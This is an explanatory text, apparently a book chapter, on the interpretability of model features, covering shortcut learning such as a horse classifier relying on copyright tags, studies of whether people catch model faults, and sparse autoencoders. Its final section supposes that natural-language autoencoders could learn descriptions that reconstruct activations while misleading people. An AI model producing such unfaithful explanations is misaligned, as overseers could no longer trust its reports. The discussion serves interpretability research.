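In the pneumonia project, doctors could question the asthma pattern because a program had printed it as a short rule. PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs that researchers used to test car and cat detectors, contained an equally simple pattern. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom. A classifier with handcrafted features used the tag to recognise horses, and nobody reported this until 2016.

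### Recognising horses by a copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two programs that decide which of 20 kinds of object a photograph contains. One was a neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, which summarise all the SIFT descriptors of a photograph in one long list. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the settings:

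1. Convert the photograph to grey and compute SIFT descriptors for overlapping patches of several sizes. Compress each descriptor from 128 numbers to 80.
2. Compare the descriptors with 256 prototypes, which are typical descriptors that a program has worked out from the training photographs.
3. For each prototype, record how many of the photograph's descriptors resemble it, how far they differ from it on average in each of the 80 numbers, and how widely they vary. That makes 1 + 80 + 80 = 161 numbers per prototype, or 41,216 in all.
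4. Do this for the whole photograph, for three strips and for four quarters, which gives 8 × 41,216 = 329,728 numbers.

People had designed every step, although the prototypes came from data. The classifier was linear, so anyone could have printed each feature's value, weight and contribution. But none of the features measured whether a photograph had a tag. A typical feature took one of the 80 compressed numbers and gave the average difference in it between a prototype and the patches in the lower left quarter that resembled that prototype. HOG describes the picture much more directly, but PhD students at MIT could still name only 23% of objects from a diagram of its values.

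The test results did not reveal the fault either, because the tag appeared about as often in the test photographs as in the training photographs. The Fisher vector classifier nearly matched the network on horses, with an average precision of 0.80 against 0.82, but trailed it by much more across all 20 categories, at 0.60 against 0.72. These scores are for ranking whole photographs, which is easier than drawing boxes around objects.

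Lapuschkin and his co-authors found the tag with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the score for "horse" to the pixels. The method first splits the score into the contributions of each number in the Fisher vector. Each number is a sum over patches, so the method divides its contribution among the patches in proportion to how much each added to the sum. For example, if a number contributes 0.6 to the score and is the sum of 4, 1 and 1 from three patches, those patches get 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The method then spreads each patch's total evenly over its pixels and displays the result as a heatmap.

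In some horse photographs, the heatmap was strongest in the lower left corner, where a closer look revealed the tag. The tag had always been visible, but Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the people who checked the collection had looked at the horses because experience had taught them that the horses mattered.

The researchers then tested whether the classifier depended on the tag. When they edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it detected one in the edited version. These demonstrations used only a few pictures, but the classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones.

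Many of the untagged photographs came from show-jumping events, and in those the classifier often relied on the hurdles. It recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and parts of the boats counted as evidence against "boat". It classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Dividing the picture into strips and quarters probably made the classifier more likely to rely on such cues, because it had separate weights for the bottom of the picture, where the tag and the water usually were.

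### A fault in the neural network

The network's heatmaps showed that it relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its score. However, the network may have had less opportunity to learn the tag, so the comparison doesn't prove that learned features are immune to such tags. It had first trained on ImageNet, which has many more photographs and includes categories such as "sorrel", a type of horse. It then trained further on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, while the Fisher vector classifier learned from the 2007 edition.

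The network had also learned a misleading clue of its own, about aeroplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers padded other pictures by repeating the pixels along their edges. This gave a wide photograph of an aeroplane in a clear sky plain blue bands at the top and bottom, and the network learned to treat such bands as evidence of an aeroplane. Padding with random noise instead lowered the aeroplane scores more than any other change the researchers tried. Adding sky-blue bands to photographs without aeroplanes tended to raise their aeroplane scores. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by their shape, so this fault was milder than the one with horses.

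People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing the fault. They found it only after a second program, SpRAy, shrank the heatmaps to 20-by-20 grids and grouped similar ones. SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, tags in upright photographs and tags in wide ones. A person still had to work out what the heatmaps in each group had in common.

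### Too many terms to read

Even when every feature has a clear name, a model can have more of them than anyone will check. Besides their pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. They trained it on 195,901 patients, each described by 3,956 features such as test results, drugs and earlier visits. The model had 4,456 terms, and a doctor who spent one minute on each term's graph would need about 74 hours to look at them all.

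The researchers instead showed, for three patients, the six terms that had raised each patient's predicted risk most. The model gave one patient a 93% chance of returning to the hospital. That patient's six terms included 40 hospital stays, 19 of them in the past 12 months, and large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. To a doctor, this suggests an infection that isn't clearing up in someone who also has heart disease.

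Together, the six terms added about 1.49 to the patient's log-odds. But going from the average rate of 8.9% to 93% takes about 4.95, so the other 4,450 terms supplied roughly 70% of the increase. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms can't fully explain a prediction, and they estimate that fewer than 100 usually matter for one patient. A doctor could review that many for a single difficult case, but someone checking thousands of predictions could not.

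A list of the terms that raise a patient's risk most would probably have missed the asthma pattern, because asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. To find it, a doctor would have had to examine an asthmatic patient and look at the terms that lowered the risk most. The full graphs showed one comparable pattern in the readmission data. Patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year had a lower predicted risk, and many of them were dialysis patients who came in once or twice a week and received regular care.

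### Features without names

Some practitioners gave up feature names altogether to save memory. They used feature hashing, which calculates each token's position in the feature vector instead of looking it up in a stored list. The calculation is a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any string into a whole number within a chosen range, such as 1 to 262,144. "Free" might always go to position 90,210. The program can therefore handle new words without making the vector longer.

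Two tokens can hash to the same position and so share one weight. If Paul Graham had hashed the 187,000 tokens of his 2003 spam filter into 262,144 positions, about half would have shared a position with another token. The weight for "free" might then partly reflect an unrelated word.

The hash also can't be reversed, so an engineer who finds a large weight at position 90,210 can't tell from the number which word it belongs to. The engineer can still explain the result for one email by hashing each word in it and looking up the weights. But someone who sorted all the weights would see only positions, not words like "george" that they might question. Keeping a record of which tokens go to which position solves this, but it uses the memory that hashing had saved.

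### Do people catch the mistakes of a simple model?

A model with two named features has none of these problems. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can read such a model are better at correcting its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

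Everyone who had a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some also saw the model's weights. In the first three experiments, the model used either all eight facts or just the floor area and the number of bathrooms. The two-feature model added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom.

The researchers could see from the weights where the model would fail. They invented an apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000, more than most buyers would pay for them in so small a home. The researchers wanted to know how far people would move away from the inflated prediction.

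| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of showing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Guess the model's prediction, see it, then estimate the price | People corrected the mistake less |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices a tenth as high | People corrected the mistake less |
| 3 | 1,000 | Estimate all the prices before learning about the model, then revise | No clear difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | See the prediction, then estimate the price | People corrected the mistake less |
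| 4, with a warning | 403 | The same, with a message about the unusual number of bathrooms | No clear difference |

Judging from the test statistics, the effect was modest, at about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, but it went in the opposite direction from what most people would expect. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so a failure to understand the model doesn't explain the effect. Yet they followed its advice on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

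Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The third experiment fits this explanation, because people had to look at each apartment and form an opinion before they saw any weights. So does the warning in the fourth, which directed their attention to the bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who knew the weights could also guess the model's inflated price correctly, and that guess may have raised their final estimate. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, since the effect returned in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's prediction.

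The participants were members of the public pricing an apartment, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model. The researchers, who were looking, found this one by reading the weight for bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. The experiments therefore count against the idea that displaying weights will make users notice errors, but not against the idea that an expert can find errors by studying them.

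### Do data scientists catch planted faults?

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested people who check models professionally. One of the two tools they studied displays the curves of additive models like those that Rich Caruana, a member of the team, had used for pneumonia. The other, SHAP, divides an opaque model's prediction into contributions from each feature. The models used census data with familiar features, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 in 1994.

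In the first part of the study, 11 data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model with one of the tools. The researchers had planted several faults in the data and asked a question about each one. They gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| The data is from 1994, so the model may not suit current data | 10 of 11 |
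| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| For 10% of the people with high incomes, 38 replaced the real age | 4 of 11 |
| Two features both record education | 3 of 11 |
| The ranges for weekly working hours are arbitrary | 3 of 11 |
| Three names refer to the same kind of government employee | 1 of 11 |

The false ages made predicted income jump at 38. One participant saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants were still confident, rating their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. The two problems that most participants noticed could be found without spotting anything odd in a graph.

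The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the graphs so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong. But few said they were suspicious, and the group was about as willing to deploy the model as people who saw the correct graphs. Overall, about two thirds of the participants considered the model ready to deploy.

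Only 5.6% of participants could accurately explain the scores in the graph for a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for the graph of a single feature. Those who used additive models read the graphs more accurately than those who used SHAP, and reported less mental effort. Participants with more machine learning experience also read the graphs more accurately, and were less willing to use the model.

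Kaur and colleagues gave every participant a tool, so the study can't show whether people would have found more or fewer faults without one. The survey participants also couldn't explore the data themselves. Still, most of these trained people missed a visible jump at age 38, even though the features were clearly named. In the pneumonia project, by contrast, the doctors who reviewed the rule at a meeting knew that asthma was dangerous. A census analyst might likewise have asked at once why people aged 38 were so rich.

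### Lipton, Rudin and the choice of model

Lipton's point about heavily engineered features counts against linear models, which often need them to predict as well as a neural network. In an earlier study of hospital measurements that Lipton cites, linear models came close to neural networks only with such features. A network usually takes raw or lightly processed data, which people do understand. Linear models keep one advantage, since mathematicians can prove that their training will arrive at a single solution.

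The horse classifier fits Lipton's argument well. People can understand a photograph but not 329,728 Fisher vector entries. But understanding the input doesn't help them much in working out how a network uses it. The tag and the blue bands were visible in the pictures, yet researchers found them only with methods that traced the programs' scores back to the pixels.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for important decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin holds that when the data consists of meaningful features, readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones. Kaur and colleagues also cite Rudin's argument that an explanation added afterwards may not faithfully represent what the opaque model does.

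The hospital readmission data supports Rudin on accuracy. The additive model had an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.784 for the best opaque model and 0.767 for a random forest. In the census data, the additive model was right 90.7% of the time and the opaque model 90.4%. With photographs, the handcrafted features did much worse than the network and weren't readable either. Lipton and Rudin can both be right, because Rudin's claim is about data with meaningful features and Lipton's is about models that need heavy engineering to compete.

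A model may no longer be readable once it is accurate enough, which is the harder problem for Rudin's side. On the readmission data, plain logistic regression reached only 0.752. The additive model that matched the best opaque one had 4,456 terms, and its designers chose to look at only a few at a time.

### Readable to whom?

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that developers and the people who use a model often need different features. In one of their projects, a linear model scored reports of possible child abuse from 1 to 20 to help social workers decide which ones to investigate. The model had more than 400 handwritten features, described in ordinary language. The social workers' confusion and distrust came mostly from these features rather than from the model or the style of explanation.

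The wording of some features was hard to follow, as in "role of child is sibling is FALSE". A developer would recognise this as one of several yes/no features made from a single question about the child's role in the case. Other features were clear but seemed irrelevant, such as whether the family received food aid. A social worker can't tell from the name whether receiving food aid is useful evidence or only a sign that the family is poor.

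In another project, six clinicians with an average of 17.5 years' experience reviewed predictions of complications after heart surgery. They found that some features summarising a patient's measurements were harder to interpret than the original signals. An average of 80 beats per minute, for example, could come from a steady pulse or from one that swung between 50 and 110, and a surgeon would treat those patients differently. The researchers therefore built a tool that showed the original signals along with each feature's contribution.

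Security analysts also got more use out of the original logs than out of their model's features. To detect infected computers, the model used features such as the number of failed requests for web addresses and how random the addresses looked, but the analysts had to investigate the particular addresses a computer had tried to reach.

The researchers drew these accounts from their own projects and didn't measure whether clearer features helped people catch more errors. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features and found that 49 claimed to produce them, but only 18 gave a concrete definition.

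They recommend converting features back into familiar terms before showing them to users. A developer may prefer a standardized temperature of 1.7, but a doctor needs the reading in degrees. They also advise marking any value that a program has filled in, because satellite engineers had needed to know which of their readings were real.

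## Why learned features replaced handcrafted ones and what people inspect now

The Fisher vectors behind the horse classifier were among the best handcrafted features for photographs. In 2012 a neural network that learned its own features beat them by about ten percentage points in a public contest, and a year later most contestants were using neural networks. Learned features replaced handcrafted ones in speech recognition at about the same time, and in chess programs several years later.

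### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people labelled. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a yearly contest that began in 2010 used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, and tested every program on the same held-out photographs. A program could make five guesses about each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

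The contest's official account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), lists the results. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used handcrafted features and had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 the best handcrafted entry, which combined Fisher vectors with linear classifiers, had an error rate of 26.2%, no better than the 2011 winner. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto reached 16.4% with a network that received only the pixels' red, green and blue values.

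Both of these entries learned only from the contest's own photographs, so extra data can't explain the gap between them, though it might for R-CNN. When the Toronto team added photographs from elsewhere in ImageNet, its error fell only to 15.3%. The result also held on data from the 2010 contest, for which *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) reports an error of 17.0%.

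The contest compared whole systems, however, and these differed in more than their features. The network had 60 million weights and ran on graphics processors. Its training also used dropout, a new method that switches off random units so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. R-CNN, with its linear final step, later gave better evidence about the features.

The winning network's error rate was 11.7% in 2013, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, the contest's last year. A trained person had an error rate of about 5%.

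### Speech recognition

Researchers in speech recognition replaced one part of their systems at a time. The older recognisers used Gaussian mixtures, formulas that estimate how likely a set of measurements is for each speech sound. From about 2009, several groups put neural networks in their place and kept most of the rest. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, collected the results:

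| Task | Hours of training speech | Error, Gaussian mixtures | Error, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The figures are word error rates, except for Bing, where they are the percentage of sentences with any mistake. On the telephone conversations, a recogniser with Gaussian mixtures needed 2,000 hours of speech to reach an error rate of 18.6%, which the network matched with 309 hours.

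These networks still received handcrafted measurements of the sound, so the table is evidence for a better learner more than for learned features alone. But the better learner also changed which measurements were worth computing. On a standard set of read sentences, the best network misidentified 22.4% of speech sounds with MFCCs as input and 20.7% with the log energies of the frequency bands. The log energies are computed the same way as MFCCs but without the last step, the cosine transform. Gaussian mixtures needed that step because they handle correlated numbers badly, whereas a network could use the detail that the transform removed.

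The frequency bands themselves stayed in use much longer. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, takes log energies in 80 mel-scale bands as its input.

### Stockfish changes its evaluation

Stockfish, a free chess program, long scored positions much as Samuel's checkers program did. People wrote terms for properties such as king safety and mobility, and volunteers tuned the weights by having versions of the program play each other. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network called NNUE, a design Yu Nasu had invented for the Japanese game shogi. In a test of 60,000 fast games against the version without it, the new version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest.

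The network received only the positions of the pieces. Each of its roughly 41,000 inputs was 1 or 0 and stood for a combination such as "king on g1, enemy knight on f4". A person had chosen to pair every piece with the king, so the inputs were handcrafted in a weak sense, but none encoded a judgement about what makes a position good. Some human judgement entered through the training data, because the network learned from scores Stockfish calculated by looking several moves ahead.

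For three years the program kept both evaluations and used the handwritten one mainly when one side was far ahead, where speed mattered more than accuracy. The developers removed it in 2023, and Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without it. The handwritten evaluation made up about a quarter of the code. The developers estimated that deleting it lowered the program's rating by about two Elo points, which means scoring 49.7% against the old version instead of 50%.

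Users lost a way to understand the program's decisions. The old Stockfish could print a table showing how much king safety, mobility and each other term contributed to the score for White and for Black. The new version can print a value for each piece, which it calculates by removing the piece and scoring the position again. This can show a player that a knight is unusually valuable in a particular position, but the player has to work out why.

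### Sutton's argument and the replies

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that such changes follow a pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but the gains level off. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it, through search or learning, eventually overtakes their program. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where he noted that researchers had given up SIFT features for networks with very few built-in assumptions.

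The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had moved their ingenuity into designing the networks. The convolutional networks that won at ImageNet apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. People designed them that way so that a network wouldn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Brooks also objected to the cost of training and doubted that computing power would keep growing as it had. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, argued that a model can do without built-in assumptions when it has plenty of examples, but needs them when it has few.

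Sutton credits the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion to massive search, but Deep Blue also recognised about 8,000 patterns that its designers had chosen, which weakens his example. Stockfish fits his argument better, though that took another 23 years. His claim is also hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that researchers just haven't replaced the remaining handcrafted parts yet, such as the mel bands.

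Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that ImageNet changed how researchers judged models as well as which models they used. Deep networks typically need large datasets and much computing power, while linear models and support vector machines can often do better with less data. ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs therefore favoured deep networks. Their success led companies to build software and processors for them, which made them easier to improve. Dotan and Milli cite an OpenAI estimate that the computation used for leading results doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards.

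The gains were still real, since the handcrafted entries had the same photographs and lost. But the contest could not show which features would be best for a hospital with 300 patients, or for a user who needs to read them. Dotan and Milli note that deep learning usually compares better on accuracy than on interpretability, so a field that ranks its models by accuracy will tend to choose it.

### How the work changed

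The sociologists Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières trace this shift in *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), using interviews and citation patterns. They write that the 2012 result shocked computer vision researchers who had spent years refining their models of images. In their account, machines that had once applied rules written by people now learned the rules from examples of the results.

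Much of the design work moved from the features to the network itself. People still have to choose the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the non-linear function that connects them. Dotan and Milli give the example of replacing smooth S-shaped functions with one that only changes negative numbers to zero, a switch many researchers consider essential to the revival of neural networks. Such a choice can matter as much as a good feature, but it doesn't describe anything about cats or cars. An expert on birds could have suggested a feature to an engineer in 2005 but would have little to say about the number of layers.

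Teams can also lose track of the handcrafted steps that remain. Warden worked with a team whose network recognised gestures from a motion sensor. When supply problems forced the team to switch sensors, accuracy fell. The network had been relying on a feature designed at another company, an estimate of the device's orientation that the original sensor produced by combining its readings. Other sensors did this less well, with delays and errors that built up over time. The team recovered much of the accuracy by giving the network the uncombined readings.

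Some practitioners kept designing features. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, many of them in banking and health care. Several said they went through lists of possible features with business analysts before building anything. One consultant called this "the first step toward making interpretable models". At some companies, data scientists and auditors together wrote a document explaining what each feature meant, how it was computed and why it did not create a legal risk.

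Later they ranked the features by importance. One interviewee found that the top few were usually obvious and that surprises began with the fifth or sixth. Others built test cases with experts, much as software engineers do. Many had tried LIME or SHAP on opaque models but felt uneasy about them, and one said that LIME's results varied greatly from run to run. Most wanted better tools for finding out how a neural network reached a prediction.

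The interviewees also described faults that inspecting a model would not reveal. In one case, after a data scientist had said to reuse the previous settings, an engineer couldn't tell whether a problem lay in the model or in the system around it. Hong and colleagues found their participants through acquaintances and referrals, so the interviews show what some practitioners do but not how common it is.

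### Where people still write features

Handcrafted features remain most useful for tables of records, such as loan applications or hospital admissions, where the columns already have meanings. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared methods on 45 such datasets and found that models built from decision trees beat neural networks when there were around 10,000 examples. In 2025, however, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues reported in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that TabPFN, a neural network trained beforehand on millions of artificial tables, did better than tree-based models on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. People can still read every column given to TabPFN, but they can't read how it combines them.

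In *Interpreting Deep Learning Features for Myoelectric Control*, Côté-Allard, Campbell and colleagues (2019) list 56 established methods for turning the electrical activity of forearm muscles into features, 25 of which measure the strength of that activity. They trained a network to recognise hand gestures from the signals of 22 people and compared its features with 79 handcrafted ones. The two sets carried different information, and the network tended not to use the sensor with the most activity, the one a designer would probably have looked at first. Earlier work had found that combining both kinds of feature gave better results than the best existing methods.

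Language models can now write features as well. *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, 2023) describes a method called CAAFE. A program gives GPT-4 a description of a dataset, the column names and a few sample values. GPT-4 writes a few lines of code for a new feature, with a sentence explaining why it might help. The program trains a classifier with and without the feature, and keeps the feature if it improves the results on held-out data. It then prompts GPT-4 for another feature.

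The added features improved results on 11 of 14 datasets and raised the average AUC from 0.798 to 0.822. A person can read both the code and the explanation. But the program would probably keep a feature that leaks the answer, such as the number of diagnoses in the pneumonia contest, so someone who knows how the records were produced still has to review the list of features.

In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate scientific articles on qualities such as rigour, novelty and grammar. They then trained ordinary classifiers on the ratings to predict how often an article would be cited or how experts would grade it. With 62 such ratings as features, the classifiers did about as well as with 768 features learned by a network built for scientific text.

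These features have clear names but, unlike the count of "free", no written definitions. A rating for rigour is whatever the language model outputs when prompted for one, and it might partly reflect the article's length or the method's fame. A reader therefore knows what the rating is supposed to measure but has to test whether it does.

### Finding features inside a network

The same problem is harder when the features have no names. Researchers who study language models first hoped that each neuron, meaning one of the numbers a layer computes, would stand for one concept. They came to think that combinations of neurons stood for concepts instead. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A network could then represent many more concepts than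 it has neurons, but nobody could identify them by looking at one neuron at a time.

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for these combinations. It is a second, much simpler network, and it works as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations, the list of numbers x that one layer produces for each token.
2. For each of n candidate features, calculate a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, and replace a negative result with zero. This gives the feature values f₁ to fₙ. Researchers usually choose an n several times larger than the number of activations.
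3. Rebuild the activations as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, where b is a constant list and each d is a list of numbers called the feature's direction.
4. Adjust all the weights, constants and directions to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) as small as possible over all the tokens.
5. Collect the passages in which each feature has its highest values, and have a person or a language model suggest a label.

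The first part of the expression in step 4 penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Suppose a layer has three neurons, with directions (1, 1, 0) for "cat", (1, 0, 1) for "chair", (0, 1, 1) for "bread" and (1, 1, 1) for "tree". The activations (2, 2, 2) could represent one cat, one chair and one piece of bread, or "tree" with a value of 2. Both reconstructions are exact, but the feature values add up to 3 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower for "tree". It is still lower if the directions are rescaled to equal length, as real programs do.

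Vondrick and colleagues had used nearly the same mathematics to turn HOG vectors back into pictures. They knew what each entry in a HOG vector measured and wanted to see what the entries showed together. Researchers studying learned features start with numbers that nobody defined, and they hope the patterns in the dictionary will be meaningful.

In October 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, reported that this worked on a very small model, which had a single layer with 512 neurons. The autoencoder found thousands of features in it, including one for text in Arabic script and one that seemed to stand for God. The paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, appeared in Anthropic's online series *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

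### Checking a label

Practitioners define a handcrafted feature before they compute its values. A count of the word "free" can be useless or badly named, but nobody needs an experiment to find out what it counts. A label on a learned feature is a hypothesis about what the feature represents, and researchers test it in several ways.

Researchers first check whether the feature stays at zero when the labelled thing is absent. In the small model, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the "Arabic" feature was active. The feature had low values on most of the remaining 19%, so a person who looked only at the top examples would have missed them. Researchers then test whether the feature responds to all Arabic text or only some of it. They can also raise the feature's value artificially and see what the model does. When Anthropic's researchers did this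 with the Arabic feature, the model wrote in Arabic script.

Another method scores each label by how closely predictions based on it match the neuron's real responses. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a label for a neuron, then use only that label to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of new text. They labelled all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, but only a little over 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect.

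Labels for sparse autoencoder features also proved less reliable than they first seemed. *God Help Us* reports that in 2024 and 2025 different teams were getting different features from the same model. A feature labelled "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no apparent connection. For practical work such as detecting lies, the features generally did no better than simpler methods.

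Unlike the list of contributions from a linear model, a list of these features also leaves out an unknown part of the explanation. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the real activations with the reconstructed ones, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Researchers still find the method useful, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) present a new version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

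Some researchers now think the original hope was closer to the truth. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a 2026 study by Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the GPT-4 labels. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". From a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. He also re-examined a well-known neuron in an image network that had seemed to respond to cats and cars for no common reason, and concluded that it detects a V shape.

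In another case, a neuron responded to words with "pr", to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali text. The strings turned out to be encoded "pr" words, and so did the Bengali once translated. This was careful investigation, but someone who keeps looking for a common theme will often find one, so the label needs testing on examples that weren't used to choose it. thezvi considers the work important but warns against reading it as a jump from 1.7% of neurons understood to 90%, because the two figures measure different things.

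### Spurious patterns in a shared model

Many teams now download a network rather than train one from scratch. The network has already learned features from a huge dataset, often without labels for any particular task, and the team trains a small classifier on top of it. A fault in the shared features can affect every classifier built on them.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The researchers first tested PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions. They trained a classifier on its features to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays came from a large, older US National Institutes of Health collection, in which nobody had COVID-19, and a smaller collection from GitHub, in which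 some patients did.

The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over patients with and without the disease. It made no mistakes on the older collection, where knowing the source was enough to give the right answer. In the GitHub collection, it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it, which is about ten mistakes because the test set contained only 25 such images. This error rate could not be seen from the overall accuracy.

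To find the cause, the researchers extended the method that had exposed the copyright tag on the horse photographs. The network represents each image as a list of numbers and measures the similarity of two images by multiplying the numbers in the same position and adding up the results. Suppose the numbers in one position are 2 for the first image and 3 for the second, which adds 6 to the similarity. If printed text accounts for 1.5 of the 2 and for 2 of the 3, the text in the two images together accounts for 1.5 × 2 = 3 of the 6. Adding up these contributions over the whole list shows which parts of the two images make them similar. For pairs of COVID-19 patients, the similarity came from writing printed on the X-rays.

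Kauffmann and colleagues then tested general-purpose networks. CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with text from the internet, gave photographs of two garbage trucks a high similarity score partly because both had a logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP identified eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers put the logo on every picture. Two other networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, did not respond to the logo, but in photographs of fish they responded to the people holding the fish. When every test photograph included a person, accuracy on 16 kinds of fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

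The researchers blame the training methods more than the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by recognising that two crops come from the same photograph. A person in the middle is enough to match the crops, so this training does little to make the network learn about the fish. A network of the same design trained on labelled photographs lost only 2.0 points on the fish test. It is less clear whether CLIP's training method is to blame, because CLIP also learned from different pictures.

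The researchers were able to repair the model without naming every feature. They measured which features in an early layer of CLIP responded most to text and removed them. Accuracy on trucks was then 85.2% on the original photographs and 85.0% with the logo added. A classifier for reading street signs would presumably need the removed features.

One of their examples used no learned features. A simple program looked for factory defects by comparing the pixels of a new photograph with those of good products. It missed 4% of the defects. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, it missed 26%, because it had been relying on fine-grained noise that the better method smoothed away. Anyone could have read the pixels and the formula, but the researchers only saw the reliance on noise when they broke the score down by how finely the brightness varied.

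### Turning activations into text

A newer approach describes a model's activations in ordinary language instead of as a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two extra copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short text about it. The second receives only that text and tries to reconstruct the activation. They train both copies together, rewarding texts that lead to accurate reconstructions.

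The reconstruction provides a way to score a description when nobody knows the right answer. A good score doesn't guarantee that the description is true, because training doesn't directly reward text for being faithful or even understandable. The two copies could in principle end up using wording that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a person. The researchers found that the texts became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings by other methods.

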